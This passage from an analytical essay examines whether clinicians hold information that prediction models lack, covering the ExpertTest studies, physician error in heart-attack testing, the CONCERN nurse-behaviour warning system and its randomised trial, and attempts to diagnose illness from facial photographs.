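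Adding inputs one at a time and repeating the test could narrow down what U contains. If matching on blood thinners and age reduced 42 against 2 to something like 12 against 10, the physicians' advantage would have come mostly from two fields the system lacked. If the imbalance remained after matching on everything in the chart, tacit judgement would become a much better explanation.

Admission can also affect the outcome. Suppose two patients have the same bleed, which would stop without treatment. The physician admits one at random, and a specialist on the ward decides to treat the bleeding. That patient now counts as harmed, while the one sent home recovers and counts as unharmed, so the physician seems to have chosen correctly even though the choice was random. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency physician, usually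 decides on the procedure, and because they could check whether discharged patients came back. But they could see returns only to the same hospital system, so they may have missed some harm among discharged patients, which would also make the physicians' choices look better than they were.

The size of this bias is unknown, but it would have to be large to overturn the result. Even without 28 of the 42 favourable pairs, the remaining 14 favourable pairs against 2 unfavourable ones would be hard to attribute to chance (p-value about 0.001).

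The problem is worse when the purpose of a decision is to change the outcome, as when a worried nurse calls for help. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to such a case, in which college advisers chose what to do for students and administrative records supplied X. The null hypothesis is that the adviser's action and the student's later results are independent given the records. Rejecting it is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers targeted their help expertly. If the help benefited everyone, students who received it would do better even if the advisers had chosen them at random.

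### Patients who look alike to a whole class of models

ExpertTest would improve if it could match patients on their full records, but it can't, because with enough inputs every patient is unique. In the analysis by Alur and colleagues, the gap between paired patients shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of patients and d the number of inputs. Halving the gap therefore takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as many patients with nine inputs, and about a million times as many with 20.

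Poor matches weaken the test and can also produce false signs of expertise. In one simulation with 500 patients and three inputs, the forecaster used only those inputs. When the researchers paired every patient, including those who were not much alike, the test was positive for hidden information every time.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried to get round this with the same bleeding patients. Sorting 2,893 of them by the nine inputs gave 669 groups of identical patients, most containing only a handful of people. That is enough to suggest that physicians add something on average, but not to find out which patients they add it for. The researchers therefore replaced "identical" with "indistinguishable to any model of a certain kind". A group of patients S is indistinguishable to a class of models F if, for every model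 f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. In plain terms, the patients in the group may differ on paper, but no model in the class can use the differences to say who will come to harm.

The class F consisted of shallow decision trees, which sort patients using at most three yes-or-no questions in a row. A learning procedure then divided the patients into seven groups by predicted risk, so that no tree in F should be able to improve the predictions much within a group. In 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions were still correlated with the outcomes within these groups.

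The framework guarantees that, within each group, a simple formula using the clinician's decision has a squared error lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, where 2α is a small allowance. Suppose a group has 100 patients, 50 of whom come to harm, and the physician admits 60, including 40 of the 50. The covariance between admission and harm is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10. Ignoring the allowance, using the physician's decision therefore lowers the squared error by at least 0.04, about a sixth of the 0.25 error without it.

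This approach supports a weaker conclusion than comparing identical pairs, because it cannot separate two explanations. A physician who outperforms every shallow tree may know something unrecorded, or may just be combining the nine inputs in a way that takes more than three questions. In the second case, a deeper tree using the same inputs might make the physician redundant.

### When to ask the physician

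For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Alur and colleagues highlight two. One automatically admits patients in the highest-risk group, 7.6% of all patients, and asks the physician about everyone else. Its results match the physicians' exactly, because they already admitted everyone in that group.

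The other policy uses the physician's judgement for only one of the seven groups and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of patients who come to harm and needlessly admits 53.6% of the rest, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. If 42% of patients come to harm, the policy makes about 135 fewer needless admissions per 1,000 patients than the physicians do, but sends home about 11 patients who come to harm. The researchers warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, since guidelines call for catching at least 99%.

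In the earlier table, admitting everyone with a score above 2, without consulting physicians, caught 97% and needlessly admitted 57%. The policy that consults physicians is only a few percentage points better. This could be chance, especially because the researchers chose the best of the 2,187 policies to display using the same 724 patients on whom they measured performance. Adding the physicians' decisions across all seven groups lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement. The physicians do have extra information, but in this form it seems to add little.

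Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) explain in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that information is valuable to a decision only if it sometimes changes the decision. Suppose a patient's recorded inputs imply a 20% risk, but the risk is 50% if the patient looks ill and 8% if the patient looks well. A hospital that admits everyone above 5% will admit this patient either way, so looking at the patient is informative but useless for this choice. A hospital with a 10% cut-off would send the patient home if they looked well.

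The missing quantity, called boundary regret, is the loss from keeping the model's choice after learning what the clinician thinks. A computer-checked proof shows that the value of asking the clinician equals the average boundary regret. In the example, a 10% cut-off implies that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless admission. If a needless admission counts as a loss of 1, admitting a well-looking patient, who has an 8% chance of being a case, has an expected loss of 0.92. Discharging that patient has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, so switching from admission to discharge reduces the loss by 0.20. About five in seven of these patients look well, so asking reduces the expected loss by 0.14 per patient. With the 5% cut-off, asking does not reduce it at all.

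Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists, five conditions and one image-reading model. The radiologists' readings clearly improved the model's predictions. But when a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a miss, about 97% of the cases with the greatest disagreement between radiologist and model had no estimated boundary regret. Shah and colleagues also compared ways of choosing 10% of the images for a radiologist to check, counting both errors equally. Choosing the images where the radiologist's reading would add the most information gained little more than choosing at random. Choosing them by boundary regret gained about twice as much.

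Triage for bleeding has a very low cut-off, which is probably why physicians' knowledge changed so few decisions. But the calculation assumes that the only possible actions are admission and discharge. A nurse who thinks a patient looks worse can also come back in twenty minutes, and her impression might prompt her to do that even if it never affects the admission decision.

### Richer inputs

X-rays and photographs are a harder test than nine numbers because they give the system much more of what a doctor can see. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading programs from a public competition on the same kind of chest X-rays. For atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, neither group was clearly more accurate overall. But all eight programs marked the condition as present in 148 of the 500 images (29.6%).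 The programs could not distinguish between these patients, while the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those who did not have the condition, though they also wrongly cleared some who did.

This result is not evidence of unrecorded information. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so everything they used about the patient was in the programs' input. The eight programs tested failed to extract it, but a better one might succeed. The study also defined the correct answer as the majority vote of five other radiologists, so it could not distinguish insight from a habit that radiologists share.

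Another experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the use of a medical record. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm received 33 features coded from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Yet among photographs to which the algorithm gave similar predictions, the human guesses still helped to predict success. The test again covered only shallow trees, so more complex models might have extracted the same information from the features. But the most likely explanation is that the coding left out something visible in the photographs, perhaps people's facial expressions.

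In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues suggest using a model's prediction as X, as a practical substitute for a full clinical record. In the sepsis comparison proposed earlier, for instance, researchers could pair patients to whom the language model gives the same risk and check whether the physicians' suspicion distinguishes those who have sepsis from those who don't. The result would apply only to that model, but that is what a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know.

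### Information or error

ExpertTest can show that doctors have information the system lacks, but not whether they use it well. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examines cases where doctors depart from a model's advice. They may be acting on information the model lacks or making a mistake, and their patients' later health can help show which.

They studied the decision whether to test emergency patients for a heart attack. Using 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital, they trained a model on 16,405 facts about each patient, a much richer X than nine inputs. Those facts still did not include how the patient looked, what the patient said beyond the main symptom, or the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

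Among patients whom physicians tested, the model separated useful tests from wasted ones. About 1% of tests led to treatment in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Whatever physicians had noticed about the low-risk patients they tested, it had not helped them find the ones with blocked arteries.

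Patients whom physicians did not test are harder to judge, because nobody knows what the tests would have found. If the model's predictions were right, there would have been about ten times as many heart attacks among high-risk untested patients as physicians had found by testing, which is implausible. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the estimated risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. So the physicians did have relevant information that the model lacked, and had often been right not to test, but this information came from a machine recording rather than intuition.

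Even so, the physicians had missed some patients. Of the untested patients in the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, while guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%. To check whether physicians had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and routine whenever a physician suspects a heart problem. The rate among these patients was 4.3%, more than twice the threshold.

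The best evidence comes from a natural experiment. Physicians tested more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients had little control over which shift they arrived on. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to patients' health on average, but for those at high predicted risk it lowered the death rate over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This is hard to explain if physicians on the other shifts had good reasons for leaving such patients untested. The result doesn't mean every high-risk patient needs a test, because many went untested even on the shifts with the most testing.

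The physicians' mistakes also had a pattern. A model with 49 variables predicted their decisions best, while predicting the actual test results took 224. The physicians gave too much weight to striking symptoms, especially chest pain, and too little to many small clues in the record. Their rule was too simple, and the software did better because it could use more variables. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had thought instead that clinicians go wrong by seeing too many exceptions to a simple rule.

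These findings are compatible with those from the bleeding patients. Both studies suggest that physicians commonly know things that are missing from X and still make poor use of X. The two sources of judgement therefore need different remedies. A model can supply the small clues that physicians overlook in the record, but only if physicians can add what they know without also overriding the model when the physicians are wrong. Whether they manage this in practice is a separate question.

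## Systems that learn from clinicians' behaviour

Doctors can enter what they know into a model, as a GP does by ticking a box for gut feeling. A model can also pick up some of it without extra work from anyone, because worried clinicians act differently and hospital software records much of what they do. For example, a doctor may order a blood test in the middle of the night, or a nurse may take a patient's blood pressure every two hours when the ward's rule is every six, or type a comment beside a normal reading. The extra readings are in X, so a model can learn that patients who get them tend to do badly, even though the grey face that caused the worry is still in U, the unrecorded information.

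Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. The nurses worry about 30 of those 50 and about 95 of the other 950, so their worry has a likelihood ratio of 6. They take extra measurements for 80% of the patients who worry them and, for unrelated reasons, for 10% of the rest. As a result, 52% of the patients who will deteriorate get extra measurements, compared with 17% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 3. Counting measurements is therefore less informative than asking the nurses, but a program can still use the count to help predict deterioration. If the nurses worried because of the patient's face and not the monitor, the vital signs themselves don't contain that information.

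### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for such traces in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test (86%), whether the test had been ordered predicted whether the patient was alive three years later, regardless of the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had a test ordered usually had lower survival than those who did not. Survival was higher for only 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

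Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test of the same kind). Result or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). The effect was large for the white blood cell count, which rises in many infections.

| When the test took place | Result | Alive three years later |
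|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

A normal blood test result at 4 am was a worse sign for survival than an abnormal one at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues write that an order at that hour "captures the physician's experience, intuition, and assessment". This is only partly right, because early-morning blood tests are much more likely to come from people who are already in hospital. Adjusting for this explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour and survival. Many hospitals also draw routine blood before the morning ward round, when nobody is especially worried about the patient.

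The models were also deliberately crude. Each used one kind of test and left out the patient's diagnoses and drugs, so the figure of 118 doesn't mean that timing would predict better than results in a good model. For 127 of the 174 tests, the best prediction used both timing and results.

Doctors also test sicker patients more. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the records of 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic. Patients whom anaesthetists had placed in class 4 (severe, life-threatening disease) had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1 (healthy). A model can therefore use the amount of data as a rough measure of how ill doctors think a patient is.

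### How much of a model's accuracy comes from testing patterns

A model may learn from clinicians' behaviour even if nobody intended it to. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) measured how far this happened in their own model. They trained it on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which complications doctors would record over the next two years. Its average AUC was 0.734, compared with 0.649 for a model that received only the number of measurements and the time they spanned.

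Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the counts alone achieved nearly two-thirds of the full model's improvement over that. Sicker patients have both more tests and worse results, so the two sources overlap, and we can't conclude that two-thirds of the full model's accuracy came from testing patterns. When the researchers scrambled which result belonged to which test, leaving the amount of testing unchanged, the model's AUC fell to 0.57. A model that relied mainly on the amount of testing would probably have lost less accuracy, although scrambled results can also mislead such a model.

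The researchers had taken precautions to keep the model from learning from doctors' suspicions. They used only 39 routine tests, averaged repeat results from the same day, and filled in missing results so that the model's input didn't show which tests a doctor had ordered. A hospital model without these precautions might depend much more on what doctors suspected.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used nurses' behaviour to help predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead in 63,285 intensive care admissions across the United States. The Modified Early Warning Score, which uses vital signs, had an AUC of 0.67. A model that used only the number of observations, not their values, also had an AUC of 0.67. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.71. The combined model produced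 about three false alarms for each correct one, compared with about seven for the warning score, and caught slightly more of the patients who deteriorated (28% against 24%).

The comparison probably makes the counts look more predictive than they are. The warning score is a weak benchmark, and for patients who recovered, the researchers used a 24-hour period that ended 12 hours before discharge. Staff tend to measure less often once a patient is nearly ready to leave, so a low count partly reflects a decision that the patient was well. That decision is still clinical judgement, but it is much easier to detect than a nurse's first unease about someone who seems stable.

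### CONCERN

The best-developed system of this kind is CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues built it to show the whole care team when a nurse seems worried. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, describe a version that counts entries in the nursing record and mostly ignores the readings. Its inputs include:

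- how often nurses measure pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and whether they take all five together or only one
- comments that nurses attach to these readings
- drugs that nurses give as needed, and scheduled drugs that they withhold
- how many notes nurses write, and whether the notes mention any of 21 topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or "general concern"
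- the month, day and hour, and how long the patient has been in hospital.

The model counts measurements, comments, drug decisions and notes separately for usual and unusual times of day, because a blood pressure reading taken at an odd hour is more likely to reflect a clinician's worry than one taken on the regular round.

Comments on blood oxygen were among the strongest signals. A patient's oxygen can look normal because the nurse keeps turning up the supply, and nurses often use the comment to point this out to the doctor. As another example, Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, describes how a nurse might withhold metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because a patient's pulse is around 60 when it is usually about 90. A pulse of 60 is normal and adds no points to a standard early warning score. The nurse's decision depends on knowing the patient's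 usual state, but the software can use that decision without this knowledge because the record shows that the nurse didn't give the dose.

The developers trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Deterioration included death, cardiac arrest, sepsis and an unplanned move to intensive care. In use, the system works as follows:

1. Every hour, it collects the patient's entries from the previous 24 hours.
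2. It runs them through a set of models suited to the patient's situation, such as being five hours into an intensive care stay on a Friday night.
3. It converts the result into green, yellow or red for low, increased or high risk.
4. It displays the colour beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

No alarm interrupts staff, but they can double-click on the colour to see which factors produced it, how the score has changed over up to 72 hours, and how the patient compares with others in the hospital.

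In the 2021 evaluation, Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN in the same statistical model as two scores based on vital signs. A red CONCERN score was associated with 6.7 times the hazard of deterioration, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 for high scores on the other two. This is good evidence that nurses' behaviour carries information those scores lack. But the outcome included unplanned intensive care transfers and calls to the hospital's emergency team, which a worried nurse can bring about, so the model was partly predicting what staff would do next.

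The developers also say that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. The figure comes from a comparison in which a red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high score on the older systems was about an event six hours later. It doesn't mean that, in a typical patient, CONCERN turned red 42 hours before the other scores became high.

### The randomised trial

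Rossetti's team tested CONCERN in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. For a year at each site, they randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to display the score and 37 to usual care. The preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), reports results for 60,893 hospital stays. The ratios below compare units that displayed the score with those giving usual care.

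| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.644 | 0.532 to 0.778 |
| Length of stay | 0.914 | 0.902 to 0.926 |
| Sepsis | 0.925 | 0.861 to 0.993 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 1.249 | 1.093 to 1.426 |

The risk of death was thus 35.6% lower. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the score (about 5.5 per 1,000) and 265 in 27,869 stays without it (about 9.5 per 1,000). The preprint reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%, as do the average stays of 157.9 hours with the score and 172.7 hours without it. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

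Cutting deaths by a third would be an extraordinary result for a coloured icon, but the rise in transfers suggests how it could work. Doctors who see that a nurse is worried may move the patient to intensive care while treatment can still help. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

The extra transfers also make the deaths harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there apparently counted as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted ratios imply that the CONCERN group had roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than it would have had under usual care. If one in five of those extra transferred patients later died, the reduction in deaths would be about 28% instead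 of 36%. The reduction would disappear only if nearly all of them had died, which is implausible, but a count of everyone who died in hospital would be more convincing.

Another problem is that the researchers excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate, or for comfort care only, before any other event. Doctors can write such orders at any point in a stay. If the score helped them recognise earlier that a patient was dying, more of these patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, lowering its death rate without anyone living longer. The size of this effect is unknown.

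Patients also moved between units, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient could therefore spend days on a ward that used the score, die on one that didn't, and be counted as a usual-care death. The usual-care group also had 12 intensive care units, while the CONCERN group had nine. The analysis adjusted for time in intensive care, but with so few units, chance could still have left one group with sicker patients.

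The team also departed from its published protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a three-phase time-series study. Rossetti explains that the final analysis compared individual stays instead of units because so many patients had moved. The change was reasonable, but it created the problem of deciding which group a patient belonged to.

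Staff in the CONCERN units received training, pocket cards and posters along with the score. The trial compared this whole package with usual care, so it can't show whether a different alert with the same training would have worked as well. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the relative benefits of rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring as uncertain. CONCERN probably helped patients, but the 35.6% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

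### Learning from what nurses write

A count of measurements can show that a nurse was worried but not why. Free text sometimes gives the reason. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, the triage nurse typically writes one to three sentences about why the patient has come and how they seem. If the nurse writes "pale and confused", what she saw moves from the unrecorded information (U) to the recorded information (X), at least for software that can process free text.

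In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024) built such software from 1,059,386 visits to four American emergency departments. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each triage note into a list of numbers. A second program combined a shortened version of the list with the patient's age, sex and vital signs to predict sepsis, with an AUC of 0.94. The system flagged 87% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those without it. Because only about 3% of patients had sepsis, 18% of those flagged had the disease.

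The system also flagged 76% of the 2,150 sepsis cases in which nobody had ordered a blood culture or the standard sepsis tests within 30 minutes of triage, compared with 97.5% of the cases in which staff had ordered them. The nurse's note and the vital signs therefore often contained enough information to suggest sepsis before anyone acted on it. However, some of these patients may have been tested later, for example at 40 minutes, rather than overlooked. The AUC of 0.94 is for the notes and vital signs combined, so it doesn't show how much the nurse's words contributed.

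Systems can also learn from pages, the short messages that hospital staff send one another. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* describes a model that predicts deterioration from 1.87 million of them. Patients who deteriorated were the subject of 17.1 pages on average, compared with 12.6 for the others. They also stayed in hospital more than twice as long, which may explain the higher number of pages. The wording of the pages could be more informative than their number, since "please come and see him" and "please renew his laxative" both count as one page.

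Current language models read notes far better than DistilBERT, but they can still use only what triage nurses chose to write. If a nurse sees that a patient is grey but writes only "abdominal pain", a better model will reason better about the pain but cannot take the patient's colour into account. Transcripts of consultations would be a richer source, because they include the doctor's questions as well as the patient's answers. A doctor who asks about headaches three times is probably worried about them, even if the final note reads "no headache".

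### If clinicians change their behaviour

The no-rules claim is not an obstacle for systems like CONCERN, because nobody has to explain what a nurse noticed or how. These systems also partly solve the missing-data problem by recording the nurse's reaction instead of the cue. But the nurse still has to notice the cue, so they don't show that an instrument could. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk and that the system shows this to the rest of the team. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that CONCERN "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses".

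CONCERN adds to the nurses' judgement by combining signs of worry from several nurses over 24 hours, weighing them consistently, and showing them to a doctor who might not have read the notes. Consistency also helped Goldberg's models of psychologists, but those models used the same test scores the psychologists saw. CONCERN relies mostly on the nurses' reactions, so it loses most of its information if the nurses stop reacting.

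The invented ward from the start of this section illustrates the possible effect. The last column counts how many of the 50 patients who will deteriorate get no extra measurements, which leads the program to rate them as safe.

| Situation | Likelihood ratio of extra measurements | Deteriorating patients without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses behave as before | 3.1 | 24 of 50 |
| Nurses notice only half as many of the patients who will deteriorate | 1.8 | About 35 of 50 |
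| Nurses notice as many, but are half as likely to take extra measurements when worried | 2.2 | 36 of 50 |
| A new rule requires extra measurements for everyone | 1.0 | 0 of 50 |

On an understaffed night, nurses may take fewer extra measurements because they don't have time. A program trained on ordinary nights would then rate their patients as being at lower risk, even as care got worse. Nurses who took part in simulations of CONCERN raised a related problem, back-charting, which means entering several readings together after the event. A nurse busy with a collapsing patient is likely to do this, so the score may be most out of date for the patient who most needs it. The developers say that software can detect back-charting, but this doesn't supply the missing entries in time.

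Under the new rule in the last row, the program gets no information from extra measurements, although patients may be safer. Templates can likewise remove information from notes. If every note contains "will continue to monitor", the phrase no longer distinguishes patients who worried the nurse from those who didn't. Monitors that enter readings automatically also remove the nurse's choice of when to measure. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments in that case, which is plausible but untested.

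The model also reproduces nurses' oversights. If nurses are less likely to notice pallor in darker-skinned patients, those patients will get fewer extra checks and lower scores. Those scores would then wrongly reassure doctors too.

Staff may also start to act on the score. A nurse who sees a red score may check the patient more often, which adds entries to the record and helps keep the score red. Less frequent checks after a green score may help keep it green, which is more dangerous because the patient could get worse while the score stays green and staff stay reassured. Some participants in the simulations also feared that the system would make staff spend less time with patients, which could weaken their bedside skills and make the score less reliable.

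Successful treatment creates a problem for retraining. If a red score brings a doctor to the bedside in time, the patient may never have an event the model is meant to predict. The record then shows many signs of clinicians' worry followed by a good outcome. A new model trained on these records would underestimate the risk associated with those signs unless its developers accounted for the treatment.

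The CONCERN team anticipated that nurses might change how they charted, and its original protocol allowed for a new version of the model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first site, the researchers concluded that no update was necessary and used the same version throughout. This is reassuring about the first year, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen after five years, when many nurses will never have worked without the score. A hospital that uses such a system should regularly check its accuracy on understaffed shifts and count how many patients deteriorated while their score was green.

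## Systems given faces, video and sound

CONCERN depends on a nurse reacting to a grey face. A camera could record the patient's colour, posture and expression directly, moving them from U to X even if nobody on the ward noticed them. But a recording helps only if a program can learn what these cues mean and act on them.

### A network trained on make-up

In *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness*, Castela Forte, Voinea and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to identify illness from faces, using endotoxin photographs. Privacy concerns make it hard to collect photographs of thousands of patients, so they used makeup to give 26 healthy volunteers pale lips, sunken eyes and drooping mouths. Software then copied this look onto 164 faces from a public database. They trained a network on these images and tested it on 38 real photographs, which showed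 each of 19 people once when sick and once when healthy.

The system classified all 19 sick faces as sick. It also classified 11 of the 19 healthy faces as sick, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 42%. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for Axelsson's untrained raters. The table applies both sets of results to 1,000 people, 50 of whom (5%) are ill.

| | Network | Untrained raters |
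|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 50 | 26 |
| Well people flagged | 550 | 285 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 8% | 8% |
| Ill people among those cleared | 0 of 400 | 24 of 689 |

An alarm from the network is no stronger evidence of illness than one from a passer-by, because both have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The network differs mainly in its cut-off. It flags 60% of people and missed none of the 19 sick faces in the test, so it could be useful for ruling illness out. But with so few sick faces, the confidence interval for sensitivity goes down to 82%, and at that sensitivity about nine of the people it cleared would be ill.

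Castela Forte and colleagues also trained networks on single parts of the face. The mouth-only network did as well as the full network, with an AUC of 0.68, while the skin-only network was barely better than chance, at 0.51. Yet pale skin was one of the clearest cues for human raters. The pallor in the training photographs came from make-up. Skin colour in a photograph also depends on the lighting, which differed between the two sets of photographs, and the researchers tried to correct for this by brightening one set.

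### Diagnosis from a photograph

Some diseases change the face far more than a few hours of mild inflammation does. *Review on Facial-Recognition-Based Applications in Disease Diagnosis* (Qiang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes programs for eight genetic diseases, and in all but one study the accuracy or AUC was above 90%. The best-known program, DeepGestalt, runs in a phone app called Face2Gene. Its developers, Yaron Gurovich and colleagues, reported in 2019 that its first ten suggestions included the right syndrome for 91% of 502 test photographs. Such a shortlist suits a specialist who has yet to order a genetic test, because a wrong suggestion does little harm.

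Screening the public would be much harder. Turner syndrome, in which a girl is born with all or part of one X chromosome missing, affects about 1 woman in 2,000. One program in the review had an AUC above 0.95. When its developers then tested it on two new people with the syndrome and 35 without, they reported a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.0%. With two patients, sensitivity can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so the 96.7% must be based on something other than the number of patients, such as repeated photographs. Even if both figures are right, screening 100,000 women would find 48 of the 50 with Turner syndrome and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

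A program can also seem more accurate than it is when the healthy comparison group is easy to tell apart from the patients. Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, gives people a round, flushed face and often makes them gain weight. In a first study, a program by Kosilek and colleagues classified 92% of people correctly. The researchers then used a comparison group of people whom doctors had suspected of having Cushing's but who turned out not to have it, and matched the two groups for body mass index. Accuracy fell to 61% for women and 67% for men. The first program had probably learned in part to recognise obesity. A later network reached 96% with 814 patients, but that is reassuring only if its comparison group was just as hard to tell apart from the patients.

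A program can also learn differences unrelated to the body. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, trained a network on 8,124 photographs of patients at their Beijing hospital and 8,124 faces from a public dataset. The network distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.94. The researchers had cropped the faces and masked the background so that the network couldn't use it. But the two sets of photographs still came from different sources, with different cameras and lighting. The network relied mainly on facial skin to identify cancer, and lighting greatly affects how skin looks. The patients also had fatter faces, which might come from the cancer, but steroid treatment can have the same effect.

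Liang and colleagues tested the network on photographs from the same two sources, so any such shortcut would have worked in the test too. They acknowledge that the network needs external validation. A better test would use photographs of people with and without cancer, taken in the same room with the same camera before anyone knew the diagnosis.

A Chinese study of coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, came closer to this. Lin and colleagues developed their network with 5,796 patients who were having their arteries examined at several hospitals, and tested it on about 1,000 patients who enrolled later. Qiang and colleagues give its AUC as 0.73, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 54%, which again gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. A photograph therefore contains some information about the arteries, but not enough to decide who needs a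 scan.

### Labels that don't come from doctors

In 2025, a team at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham published FaceAge, a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. According to the project's page, *FaceAge*, the developers trained it on the faces of 58,851 healthy people and then ran it on photographs of 6,196 patients with cancer. The patients looked about five years older than they were, on average, and those who looked older tended to die sooner. Because the training label was each person's actual age, nobody had to judge what an ill face looks like. The information about health comes from the difference between the estimated age and the actual one.

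Mass General Brigham reports that FaceAge beat clinicians at predicting the short-term survival of patients having palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure. According to Cancer World, physicians' AUC for predicting survival rose from 0.74 to 0.80 when they had the FaceAge estimate, so the photographs evidently contained information they had not used.

But the clinicians judged photographs and chart details without meeting the patients for the study. A doctor who watches someone walk in and sit down has more information, so the study doesn't show that FaceAge outperforms judgement at the bedside. It also measured predictions, not their effect on treatment. A better forecast could spare a dying patient weeks of radiotherapy, but it could also lead a doctor to withhold treatment from someone who merely looks old. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following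 Radiation Therapy*, a study of patients with early lung cancer, mentions that its face-age model did not account for the influence of sun exposure or cosmetic procedures.

The knee X-ray model that Blease describes, published by Emma Pierson and colleagues in 2021, is the clearest case of a machine finding a signal that doctors miss. Black patients in their data reported more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists had graded as equally severe. The model, which had learned from patients' own pain scores, accounted for far more of this gap than the radiologists' grades did, even in patients it had not been trained on. Much of the cause was therefore visible in the knee, but the standard grading scale, which dates from the 1950s, didn't capture it. The extra pain would usually be attributed to something outside the knee, such as stress.

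*Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a 2026 review, describes neural networks that estimate a person's age from an ordinary chest X-ray. This estimate predicts death even after researchers adjust for established risk factors. A radiologist looking for pneumonia has no reason to estimate the patient's age, and might not be able to do it well.

### Cameras in intensive care

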